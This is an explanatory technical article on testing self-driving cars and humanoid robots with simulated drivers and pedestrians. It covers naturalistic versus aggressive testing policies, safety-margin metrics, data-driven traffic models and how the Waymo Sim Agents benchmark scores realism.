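# Simulated drivers and crowds as tests of autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots: realistic versus deliberately aggressive behaviour

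## What does it mean to test a robot with simulated people?

Testing with simulated people checks whether a robot can move among humans without hurting them. The robot may be a self-driving car or a humanoid, a roughly human-shaped machine that walks on two legs. Engineers put the robot, or a software copy of it, into a scene where they control everyone else, such as the driver in the next lane, the pedestrian at the kerb or the crowd in a station hall. They run the scene repeatedly and record how close the robot comes to an accident. Much of this testing happens in simulators, though car testers also use tracks, where dummy vehicles and jointed mannequins stand in for other road users. Engineers test this way because a mature robot fails so rarely that waiting for accidents on real streets takes too long, and staging accidents with living people would be unethical.

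The result of a test depends heavily on how the simulated people behave. They can imitate ordinary drivers and pedestrians or be deliberately aggressive, and a robot that copes well with ordinary behaviour may do badly when the behaviour is aggressive. Most of the evidence comes from driving, which has large records of human behaviour and decades of test standards. Research on humanoids in crowds is newer, and there is much less of it.

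### What the tester controls

The *tested robot* is the vehicle or humanoid whose safety testers want to measure. They usually treat it as a black box, which means they put it in situations and watch what it does without reading its software. They do this because a mathematical proof of safety has to consider every possible execution, which scales badly to large systems, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020).

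The simulated drivers and pedestrians around the tested robot are called *background agents*. Each run begins from a *starting state*, which gives everyone's position and speed, and either passes without incident or ends in a *failure event*, which the tester has to define beforehand. For a car, this is normally a collision, but a humanoid can also fall over. *LiDAR-based Humanoid Navigation in Dynamic, Non-Convex Environments via Spatio-Temporal Safe Corridors* (2026), a simulation study of the two-legged robot Digit among human actors and obstacles, counts a fall once the torso drops below half a metre or tilts by more than 45 degrees. Most of the failures were falls, so a tester who looked only for collisions would have missed most of them.

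The last piece is the *operational domain*, meaning the roads, places, speeds and conditions in which the robot's makers expect it to work. It limits which starting states are worth trying. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) introduces its definitions with a very small example, in which one car follows another in a lane. Three numbers describe the scene: the gap between the cars and the speed of each. The tester caps the gap because a lead car far ahead has little effect on safety. A failure is a gap below zero.

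The same paper writes the whole arrangement as one equation:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t); ω(t))

Here s(t) is the state of the scene at time t, and u(t) is the testing action, which the tester chooses. The symbol ω(t) covers whatever nobody controls, such as wind, road friction, or randomness in the robot's own software. The function f takes these three inputs and produces the state one time step later.

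Here the tester sets u, which may be the acceleration of the car in front, the next step of a pedestrian, or the force that shoves a humanoid's torso. In control theory, u is usually the robot's own command, but here the tested robot is part of f, together with the physics of the road and the tyres. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*. A new version of the robot's software gives a new f, even if the body has not changed. Because the robot is a black box, the tester does not know f and can only sample it.

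How does the tester choose u? Usually by a rule that looks at the current state and returns an action:

u = π(s)

This rule π is the *testing policy*. It can be one line ("brake at a constant rate until you stop") or a neural network with thousands of parameters, and it may include randomness. Once the tester has fixed π, only the starting state is left to choose, and the scene then runs without further input. At each step, the policy moves the background agents based on the current state, the robot responds, and the physics determines the next state. This cycle repeats, often ten times a second, until the run ends or there is a collision.

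### Scripted people and people who react

In an *open-loop* test, the tester fixes all the background agents' actions in advance, and the agents carry them out whatever the robot does. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, tests automatic braking behind another car this way. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the tested car follows a dummy vehicle at the same speed, one second behind. The dummy then brakes at 4 m/s² and must stay within 0.5 km/h of a prescribed speed profile almost until it stops. The Digit study includes an open-loop test of a humanoid, with random pushes of up to 50 newtons on the torso every two seconds, regardless of how the robot is standing.

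In a *feedback test*, the background agents react to the car or robot being tested. If the tested car slows, the car behind it slows too, and if the robot hesitates, a pedestrian may go first.

Scripted tests are easy to repeat, and a poor result can be traced to the system under test. Replaying recorded traffic around the tested vehicle offers the same advantages. It is also an open-loop test, but its script is a recording of real drivers. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving model among reacting agents but deliberately evaluates it in replay. With reacting agents, a poor result might come from the model that moves the other cars rather than the system under test.

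Replay becomes unrealistic as soon as the tested car does something the original driver did not. If it brakes a little earlier, for example, the recorded car behind cannot react and drives into it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, tested driving software with both replayed and reactive traffic in scenes rebuilt from real recordings. In the reactive version, each car keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes by a standard car-following rule and later returns to its recorded schedule. They found that replay inflates the total number of collisions but undercounts those the tested car causes. The undercount is more worrying, because testers could treat replay as a strict test if it only added false alarms.

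Reacting agents have to react plausibly, of course, and a simple braking rule captures only part of what drivers do. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark for driving software, replaces such a rule with agents that learned their behaviour from data. (One warning about vocabulary: papers on driving software often use "open-loop" for something else, namely scoring a planned path against a recorded one without letting the car drive at all.)

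### Copying the world or attacking the robot

Besides choosing whether simulated agents react, a tester chooses what they try to do. In the 2022 paper, Weng and colleagues distinguish two uses of a testing policy. It can emulate the behaviour the robot will meet in its domain, such as the habits of human drivers or the flow of a crowd, or it can test the robot harder by favouring high-risk actions in the scene's current state. A *naturalistic testing policy* is an emulating policy fitted to records of real people so that each action occurs about as often as in real life. An *aggressive testing policy* is one designed or trained to make the robot fail.

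A tester can use a naturalistic policy to estimate how often the robot will fail in use. Corso and colleagues express this failure rate as an expected value. Each run scores 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it does not, and the scores are averaged over runs drawn with their natural probabilities. If 3 runs in 100,000 fail, the estimate is 3 in 100,000. The estimate applies to real streets only to the extent that the simulated people behave like real ones, with each behaviour occurring at its real frequency. It also takes many runs, because nearly all of them are uneventful. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent in the simulation and then reweights the results to correct for this.

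Testers use an aggressive policy to find situations in which the robot fails. Engineers call this search falsification, and one failing run is enough to show that the robot can fail. The share of runs that fail does not indicate how often the robot would fail on the street, because the policy chose dangerous actions on purpose. But a failing run gives engineers a concrete sequence of events to replay and study. A third approach, between realistic and aggressive testing, searches for the failing run most likely to occur under natural behaviour.

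The weak point of falsification is coverage. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that these searches tend to settle on one failure, perhaps the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. So when an aggressive test finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

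Many tests use simulated people who are neither realistic nor deliberately aggressive. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tests a ground robot among simulated pedestrians who walk between random goals and, by design, do not avoid the robot. The best controller in the study succeeded in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. The study uses these figures to compare controllers, and they are good for that purpose. They do not show how often the robot would fail on a real pavement, where most people step aside, or in the worst case, where people try to get in its way.

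### Measuring how close it was

A pass-or-fail result leaves out most of what happened in a run. A car passes whether it stops ten metres short or ten centimetres short. Testers therefore measure the robot's distance from failure, called the *safety margin*, in several units.

The simplest safety measure is the minimum gap, the smallest distance between the robot and anything it might hit during the run. It is easy to compute, and search algorithms often use it as a guide, since a shrinking gap means the tests are getting closer to a collision. But it ignores speed, which makes a one-metre gap much more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park.

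Time to collision also accounts for speed. It is the time left before contact if everyone keeps moving as they are. For one car behind another at steady speeds, that is the gap divided by the closing speed. The measure goes back to work by Hayward in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). It can miss danger. Two cars two metres apart, both travelling at 30 m/s, have an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) add in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that it is often infinite at junctions too. Even when two paths cross, a simple forecast seldom puts both cars at the crossing point at exactly the same instant.

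Required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking that still avoids contact. For a follower at speed v₁ and a leader at speed v₂, a distance d apart, with the leader braking at a rate b, it comes to

b + (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d)

as long as the follower is the faster car and the leader keeps moving until their speeds match. If the leader stops sooner, the follower has to stop within the gap plus the leader's own stopping distance. This measure has the advantage that one can hold it against what the brakes can deliver. A required 3 m/s² is routine for a car that can manage 8 and hopeless for a loaded vehicle that can manage 2.

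Those three describe a single run, while the other two, failure rate and the set of starting states survived, need many runs. Failure rate is the share of runs that end in a failure event. The set of starting states survived contains the gaps and speeds from which the robot gets through. Two robots with equal failure rates can have different sets, since one may do badly at short gaps and the other at high speeds. Testers can't try every starting state, so they work with a statistical version of this set, called the almost safe set.

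### One follower, several leaders

Two cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 20 m apart. The car behind is the robot being tested. It reacts one second after the car in front starts to brake, then brakes at 6 m/s².

If the leader brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it slows to 18 m/s during the follower's reaction time, and the gap shrinks by 1 m, to 19 m. From then on the follower loses speed faster than the leader. Half a second later both are doing 17 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by another half metre, to its minimum of 18.5 m.

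If the leader now brakes at 6 m/s², after one second the gap is 17 m and the follower is 6 m/s faster. Both cars then brake equally hard, so the speed difference stays at 6 m/s until the leader stops, 3 m ahead. The follower needs exactly 3 m to stop from that speed, so it comes to rest with its bumper touching the leader's.

| Leader brakes at | Smallest gap | Shortest time to collision | Braking the follower needs once it reacts | Starting gaps it survives at 20 m/s |
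|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 18.5 m | 9.5 s | 2 m/s² | over 1.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 14 m | 4.5 s | 4 m/s² | over 6 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0 m | 0 s | 6 m/s² | over 20 m |

The braking column follows a simple pattern because the 20 m gap is exactly the distance the follower covers while it reacts. After that it must brake as hard as the leader did. (The short formula would give 7.1 m/s² in the last row, since it takes no account of the leader coming to a standstill.)

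The follower has the same reaction time and brakes in every row, but its margin is generous by every measure at the top of the table and gone at the bottom. Its failure rate also depends on how the leader behaves. Suppose, for illustration, that real leaders brake harder than 6 m/s² in one braking event out of 10,000. This follower, starting 20 m back, would then fail once in 10,000 runs under a naturalistic policy and in every run under an aggressive policy that always brakes harder than 6 m/s².

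A margin therefore depends on both the robot and the testing policy, so a figure quoted for the robot alone is incomplete. Corso and colleagues make the general point that a requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians" involves the pedestrians as much as the car. This also means that a robot may pass because it is sturdy or because the policy was too mild to test it hard enough.

Official tests have the same property. In the car-to-car test from Euro NCAP (2023), both cars drove at 50 km/h, and the leader braked at 2 or 6 m/s² from either 12 or 40 m ahead. If the leader reaches full braking at once, the follower in this example avoids a collision in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the leader brakes at 6 m/s² from 12 m ahead, the follower hits it at about 17 km/h. (The protocol allows the leader up to a second to reach full braking, which makes the test easier for the follower.)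 Under the 2026 rules, with one second of headway and a leader that brakes at 4 m/s², the same follower avoids a collision at every test speed from 30 to 130 km/h.

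## How is a driving policy built from records of human driving?

The car-following example assumed a figure for how often real leaders brake harder than 6 m/s². A naturalistic testing policy has to take such rates from recordings, for every action in every situation the tested car may meet. The rule π therefore gives a probability P(u|s) for every possible action u in each state s, and the simulator draws one action at random according to these probabilities.

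### Counting what drivers did

The simplest way to find P(u|s) is to count how often drivers took action u in state s. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) did this for motorway traffic, using recordings from two University of Michigan programmes. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment (SPMD) covered 34.9 million miles with 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor, 98 of them fully instrumented sedans. In the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety System programme (IVBSS), 108 drivers used sixteen instrumented Honda Accords for about six weeks each. The instruments logged the car's speed, acceleration and position in its lane, and the distance and speed of neighbouring vehicles, ten times a second.

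Feng and colleagues kept only motorway driving at 20 to 40 m/s (72 to 144 km/h), on dry roads and in daylight. That left 1.86 × 10⁸ data points, with about 14,000 lane changes. The filters also set the operational domain, because the remaining data contain no rain, darkness or traffic jams.

They then sorted the data into six driving situations. Two concern speed: driving with a free road ahead and following another car. The other four concern lane changes: cutting in ahead of a car in the next lane, and changing lanes with zero, one or two adjacent vehicles. A few numbers describe the state in each situation. For following, they are the car's own speed, the gap and the speed difference, all rounded into bins. A driver in any state has 33 possible actions, namely a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations from −4 to +2 m/s² in steps of 0.2. The probability of an action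 is its observed frequency:

P(u|s) = (times drivers in state s took action u) / (times drivers were in state s)

In one of the plotted states, a car is 30 m behind another and both are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Most drivers in this state roughly hold their speed. The table below groups the 33 actions into seven rows. Its numbers are made up, but their distribution has the right general shape.

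| Action in the next second | Probability (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Change to the left lane | 0.01 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² or harder | 0.02 |
| Brake at 0.4 to 0.8 m/s² | 0.12 |
| Hold speed, within 0.2 m/s² | 0.70 |
| Accelerate at 0.4 to 0.8 m/s² | 0.12 |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² or harder | 0.02 |
| Change to the right lane | 0.01 |

To move the car, the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes down the table, adding up probabilities until the sum passes that number. A draw of 0.93 lands in the fifth row, so the car might accelerate at 0.6 m/s². One second later it is travelling at 30.6 m/s and, if the leader has held its speed, the gap is 29.7 m. The simulator looks up this new state and draws again. It moves all the other background cars in the same way at the same time, drawing independently for each. The starting positions and speeds also come from the recorded distributions.

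Because each choice has a known probability, so does a whole run:

P(run) = P(s(0)) × the product of P(uᵢ(k)|s(k)) over all cars i and time steps k

Importance sampling uses this product to calculate its weights.

The method has some limits. No simulated car can brake harder than 4 m/s², so the method cannot reproduce the earlier example, in which the follower could not cope with a leader braking at 6 m/s². Drivers also have no lasting temperament. They all draw from the same tables afresh each second, so a tailgater may turn cautious a moment later. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) built the same kind of tables in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, and they list this uniformity and the absence of lorries among the limitations of their work. When a simulated car reached a state that no recorded driver had been in, they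 used a formula to control it.

### Driving by formula

That formula was the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule from traffic engineering. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap g to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv:

a = A × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g\*/g)²]

g\* = g₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(Ac)))

A is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the driver's desired speed, and δ an exponent that controls how acceleration decreases near that speed. The desired gap g\* combines a standstill distance g₀, a time headway T, and a term that grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The constant c is a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v₀, and in traffic it brakes whenever the gap is too small for its speed.

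Yan and colleagues fitted the constants to the Michigan recordings and got A = 0.8 m/s², v₀ = 37 m/s, δ = 3, c = 1.3 m/s², g₀ = 0.1 m and T = 0.8 s. For the car 30 m behind another at 30 m/s, these values give a desired gap of 24.1 m and an acceleration of −0.14 m/s², which is close to what the average driver does. Different constants can give a very different result. Feng and colleagues used the same formula to represent an automated car, with a headway of 1.5 seconds and a standstill distance of 5 m, and with their settings the car brakes at 4.6 m/s² in the same situation.

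Even a well-fitted formula always gives the same acceleration for the same state. For states without data, Yan and colleagues added randomness by drawing the acceleration from a normal distribution centred on the formula's value, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². In the example state, however, this method would produce braking harder than 2 m/s² only about three times in ten billion draws, so the simulation would almost never include the hard braking by a leader that is needed to test a follower.

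Yan and colleagues showed how this affects a safety test by sending one simulated automated car on 400 m drives, five million in each of two kinds of traffic. In the first, the surrounding drivers followed the fitted formula, and in the second they followed the team's tables. The formula traffic produced no accidents, while the table traffic produced 276, or 5.5 in every 100,000 drives. Nobody can check the table traffic's accident rate against real roads, because the tested car existed only in software. But the formula traffic's rate of zero is too low if real drivers behave anything like the recordings.

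The cause is that engineers designed such rules to reproduce the flow of traffic, and according to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) they have limited realism when vehicles come into conflict. One remedy is to add human errors at random, as *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does with the Intelligent Driver Model for city traffic. The paper adjusts the probability of each error until the simulated crashes match five years of Michigan crash records in number, type and location. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) states that such a calibration assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes. That seems reasonable as long as errors are rare and seldom coincide.

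Log replay avoids all this modelling and keeps the hard braking of real drivers. But replayed cars cannot react to the tested car, whose position drifts further from the original driver's over time. If the tested car travels 2 m/s slower than the original driver did, a replayed car 30 m behind will hit it after 15 seconds. Replay is therefore most useful for short scenes in which the tested car behaves much as the original driver did.

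### Small errors over a long drive

Frequency tables can respond, but unlike replay, they can closely match real drivers at every step and still drift away from real driving over a long run. Suppose the tables make cars accelerate by 0.02 m/s² too much on average, a tenth of the width of one acceleration bin. If nothing corrected the speed, the cars would be 12 m/s too fast after ten minutes.

Yan and colleagues ran their tables for 15 minutes on a simulated three-lane motorway. The distribution of gaps was roughly right, but the distribution of speeds was not. The mismatch in speeds, measured by the Hellinger distance, was 0.79, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

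Their correction works on the long-run behaviour of the tables. With a free road ahead, the next speed depends only on the current speed and the action drawn. The tables therefore define a matrix M that holds the probability of moving from each speed bin to each other bin in one step. After a long time the share of cars in each bin settles at a distribution p that another step leaves unchanged:

p = pM

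One can calculate p without running the simulation. Yan and colleagues then looked for the tables closest to the original counts for which p equals the recorded distribution of speeds. This is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. They treated car-following similarly, assuming that the car in front has already settled into a steady state. The mismatch in speed fell to 0.15. The corrected tables no longer match the counts exactly, so they are slightly less accurate at each step in order to stay realistic over the whole drive.

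### Why tables fail in cities

On a motorway, a driver mostly responds to the car ahead. Twenty bins of speed, twenty of speed difference and a hundred of gap make 40,000 states, which 186 million data points can cover fairly well. At a roundabout, a driver has to watch several cars, and describing each one's position, speed and direction takes four numbers. With only ten bins for each number, eight cars make 10³² states, so almost every state in a simulation would be one that nobody had recorded. No amount of recording could fill a table of that size. Feng and colleagues expect their approach to extend to more complex scenes, given enough data, but it would also need strong assumptions about which cars a driver ignores.

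The assumption that drivers choose independently is also harder to defend in a city. Two drivers who reach a narrow gap at the same time watch each other and settle who goes first. If simulated drivers each choose an action without regard to the other, both may enter the gap.

A neural network avoids the table by treating similar states alike, so it can give an answer for a state that is not in the data. The basic training method is called behaviour cloning. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write it as the search for network parameters θ that minimise

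L(θ) = (1/N) × the sum of ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ) over N recorded examples

Here sᵢ is a recorded state, aᵢ is what the driver did, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from aᵢ. If ℓ is the squared error and the output is a single action, the network learns the average of the drivers' actions. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average is to drive into it. A policy used for testing also needs to reproduce the full range of behaviour, so traffic models predict a distribution of actions.

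### NeuralNDE and the problem of too many crashes

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early example, NeuralNDE, which was trained on data from a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. Roadside sensors there tracked every vehicle 2.5 times a second. The network is a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, and it relates each vehicle to all the others, for up to 32 vehicles. It takes in their positions and headings over the past two seconds and predicts their movements over the next two.

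For each coordinate of each vehicle it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If a is the recorded value, the training penalty is

ln σ + (μ − a)² / (2σ²)

A large σ reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but raises the first term. The network does best when σ matches the real uncertainty, so it learns a narrow spread where drivers are predictable and a wide one where they differ. Each prediction depends on the recent movements of all the vehicles, but the model then draws each vehicle's next position separately, so two drivers cannot coordinate within a single step.

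To limit the build-up of errors, Yan and colleagues added a second network during training. This network learned to distinguish simulated trajectories from recorded ones, while the driving network learned to produce trajectories that the second network could not distinguish from recorded ones.

This produces realistic ordinary traffic but far too many collisions. Real drivers at this roundabout crash about once in 8,300 km of combined driving, so the recordings consist almost entirely of safe driving. Cars there constantly pass close to each other, and a small error in a predicted position can make two of them overlap. Yan and colleagues therefore check each step before it takes effect. When the predicted positions contain a collision, the simulator lets it happen with a certain probability. Otherwise, another network shifts the vehicles to nearby safe positions. That network learned from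 a simple physical rule in which two vehicles about to collide push each other apart along their directions of travel. Yan and colleagues report that it reduces the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

Yan and colleagues use real crash records to set the probability that the simulation lets a collision happen. They start with a guess, run the simulation, and multiply the guess by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one. If a guess of 0.10 produces five times the real crash rate, the next guess is 0.02. They repeat this until the rates agree, then adjust the probability for each type of crash separately. If rear-end collisions make up 40% of crashes in police reports but only 20% in the simulation, their probability doubles from 0.02 to 0.04.

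Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. Because the model was calibrated to match the real crash rate, this agreement shows that the calibration worked, but not that the network learned how people crash. The match on near misses is better evidence, because Yan and colleagues did not tune the model to them, and the simulated distances and timings were still close to the real ones.

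A tester who puts a robot into this traffic also has to decide how to handle collisions that involve it. If the correction moves background cars out of the robot's way, it will hide some of the robot's mistakes. The recordings also show people driving among other people, and Yan and colleagues point out that drivers may behave differently around an automated car. A model fitted to such data cannot reproduce any such difference.

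### Movements as tokens

NeuralNDE needed its own sensors and several years of police reports for a single roundabout. Most newer models train on large collections of recordings from many places, such as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and treat traffic much as a language model treats text. They divide each vehicle's path into short movements, typically half a second long, and replace each one with the nearest entry, called a token, in a fixed vocabulary. One token might stand for driving straight on at a particular speed and another for a slight left turn while braking.

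SMART, a model from 2024 that many later ones build on, predicts the next token for every vehicle from the map and everything that has happened so far. Its training data held more than a billion tokens. The probability of a run is again a product:

P(run | map) = the product of P(next token of vehicle i | all earlier tokens, map) over all vehicles and time steps

This has the same form as the formula for the frequency tables, with the vocabulary in place of the 33 actions, the full history in place of the binned state, and a network in place of the lookup. The distribution can again have several peaks, so a car at a junction may be likely to turn left and also likely to go straight on, without ever steering between the two. The single bell curve used in NeuralNDE cannot represent two separate peaks.

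*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 traffic models on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark that scores simulated traffic for realism. Token-based models took the first three places: RLFTSim itself, TrajTok, and a version of SMART given an extra round of training called CAT-K. UniMM, a 2025 model that mixes several predicted distributions, came fourth. The best of the diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into trajectories for the whole scene, was well behind.

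Tokens also have a drawback for testing. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that a vehicle may be slow to respond in fast-changing traffic because it commits to each movement for half a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 m in that time.

### Training a model on its own mistakes

Token models drift for the same reason frequency tables do. In training, the model always predicts the next movement from a recorded history, but in a simulation it predicts from its own earlier predictions. Suppose it places a car 20 cm too far to the right. The recordings contain few cars in that position, so the next prediction is a little worse and moves the car further out. Other vehicles respond to the misplaced car, and the error spreads. Yan and colleagues could correct their tables by calculating the long-run behaviour the tables would settle into, but that calculation needs a short list of states, and a city scene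 has too many.

*Closed-loop fine-tuning* deals with this by continuing training inside the simulation. The model drives all the vehicles for a while, and the training then adjusts it based on how the run turned out. This gives the model practice in the situations that its own errors create.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a good run. At each step, CAT-K takes the model's few most probable movements and picks the one that ends nearest to the recorded path, so the model learns to recover from small deviations. But the recording is a poor guide once the scene has unfolded differently. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that gets into a dangerous situation the real car never met. A human driver in that situation might be very unlikely to swerve back to the recorded path.

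RLFTSim instead rewards runs for being realistic as a group. It starts from a small version of SMART and simulates each recorded scene four times. For features such as speed, distance to other vehicles, time to collision and distance to the edge of the road, it sorts the values from the four runs into 20 bins and calculates the probability of the bin that contains the real value. The benchmark's realism score, R, is a weighted combination of these probabilities, and it is higher when the real scene is typical of the simulated runs.

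R belongs to the group, while training needs a reward for each run. Ahmadi and colleagues get one by leaving runs out:

reward for run i = (average of R₋ⱼ over all runs j) − R₋ᵢ

R₋ᵢ is the score of the group without run i. If the group scores 0.78 without any one of the first three runs but 0.74 without the fourth, the average is 0.77, so the fourth run gets a reward of +0.03 and the others get −0.01 each. Training then makes the movements in the fourth run more likely and those in the others less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model close to the original. As the number of runs N grows, the random variation in this reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N², whereas it hardly shrinks if each run is scored separately.

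One pass through the data raised the score on the benchmark's private test set from 0.7824 to 0.7867. TrajTok had 0.7861 and the CAT-K version of SMART 0.7856. These gaps are small, given that a score's standard error is about 0.0003. A comparison of different rewards on the validation data is more informative:

| Reward used in fine-tuning | Realism score | Distance of the closest run from the real path |
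|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.7804 | 1.302 m |
| Closeness to the real path | 0.7801 | 1.320 m |
| No collisions, no leaving the road | 0.7786 | 1.346 m |
| Leave-one-out realism | 0.7830 | 1.315 m |

A reward for staying near the recording improved nothing, not even closeness to the recording. A reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road made the traffic less realistic, which is a risk for anyone who builds a testing policy by punishing every crash. The leave-one-out reward did best, but it had an advantage because its model was trained on the same score later used to rank the models. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score a proxy for realism and suspect that models may be reaching the limits of the metric.

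Closed-loop fine-tuning can also make simulated drivers follow instructions. In a second version of RLFTSim, the tester gives vehicles a destination, and the share that fail to pass within two metres of it falls from 16.6% to 9.2%, with almost no loss of realism. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and trains small add-on layers that accept a sketched path, a sentence or a code for a driving style. These layers needed 1% or less of the available labelled examples and cut the distance between the simulated and intended paths by up to 83%. The instructions in that test came from the vehicles' real future paths, so part of the gain comes from giving the model information about what happened next. With either method, a steered car can still move like a human-driven one, but the tester decides how often it cuts in or turns across traffic.

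## How closely do simulated drivers match real ones?

The models in the previous section are scored on one public benchmark, where the best scores now differ by less than 0.002. A tester who wants to use one of these models as a naturalistic testing policy needs to know what that score measures. A model can reproduce ordinary driving very well and still get the rare dangerous moments wrong, and how often the tested car crashes depends on those moments.

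### How the Sim Agents Challenge works

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, launched the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023. A paper of the same name (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. A model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded motion, and must simulate the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start. A scene can include up to 128 of these, counting the Waymo car that made the recording. The model produces 32 simulations of each scene, called rollouts, which can differ because its choices are partly random. The test set has 44,920 scenes.

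Each scene has only one recorded future, so the organisers can't compare the distribution of simulated futures with the distribution of real ones. Instead, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, they use the 32 rollouts to estimate how probable each kind of motion is, then look up the probability of what really happened.

Take the speed of one car. The 32 rollouts of 80 steps give 2,560 simulated speeds, which the scoring program sorts into the bins of a histogram. The share of speeds in each bin is its estimated probability. The real car also has a speed at each of the T recorded steps, and each one falls into a bin with some probability pₜ. The score for this feature is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

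m = exp[(1/T) × the sum of ln pₜ over the recorded steps]

Suppose the real car's speed falls half the time in a bin with 40% of the simulated speeds and half the time in a bin with 10%. The score is then √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. For collisions, each rollout counts as a yes or a no. If the real car did not collide but the simulated one does in 2 of the 32 rollouts, the score is about 30/32, or 0.94.

The 2025 version of the metric has ten features in three groups. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SMART-R1, a version of SMART with extra reinforcement learning. The last column below gives SMART-R1's results, as listed in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

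| Group | Features | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning rate, change in turning rate | 20% | 0.494 |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to nearest object, time to collision | 45% | 0.811 |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to road edge, running a red light | 35% | 0.919 |

The weighted average is 0.7855. According to Cornelisse's analysis of the benchmark, *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, collisions and leaving the road each make up 25% of the total.

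Even a perfect copy of the recording scores below 1, because the simulated speeds of a car that speeds up are spread over many bins instead of falling into one. Cornelisse submitted the recorded paths, repeated 32 times, for scenes without collisions or cars off the road, and got 0.820. A policy that moved at random got 0.454. The range between a random policy and a perfect copy is therefore much narrower than 0 to 1.

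### The best scores, and a simulator built on rules

Waymo revises the metric from year to year, so scores are comparable only within one version. MVTE, the 2023 winning model, scores 0.645 on the 2023 version and 0.730 on the 2024 version.

Among 2025 models, SMART-R1 (0.7855) and TrajTok (0.7852) score highest on the 2025 version. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for RLFTSim, while RLFTSim's own paper reports 0.7867. The two RLFTSim scores probably differ because Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model in their comparison full marks for the red-light feature. The standard error is about 0.0003, so the order of RLFTSim, SMART-R1 and TrajTok means little. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026, though the leaderboards still accept entries.

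SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, uses hand-written rules for following, changing lanes and crossing junctions. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) describes software that converts Waymo's scenes into SUMO road networks, fills in missing traffic-light states and draws each driver's settings at random. On the 2024 version of the benchmark, SUMO scored 0.6532 with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while an 8-million-parameter version of SMART, a data-driven simulator, scored 0.7511.

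SUMO reaches 87% of the best model's score, according to Liang. That figure overstates how close SUMO is, because even Cornelisse's random policy reached 55% of the recording's score. Liang also ran three simulators for 60 seconds instead of eight seconds, and the ranking changed.

| Simulator | Realism score (8 s, 2024 version) | Distance of closest rollout from real path (8 s) | Collision rate (60 s) | Off-road rate (60 s) |
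|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7511 | 1.54 m | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots | 0.6988 | 1.88 m | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.6532 | 5.83 m | 0.47% | 0.73% |

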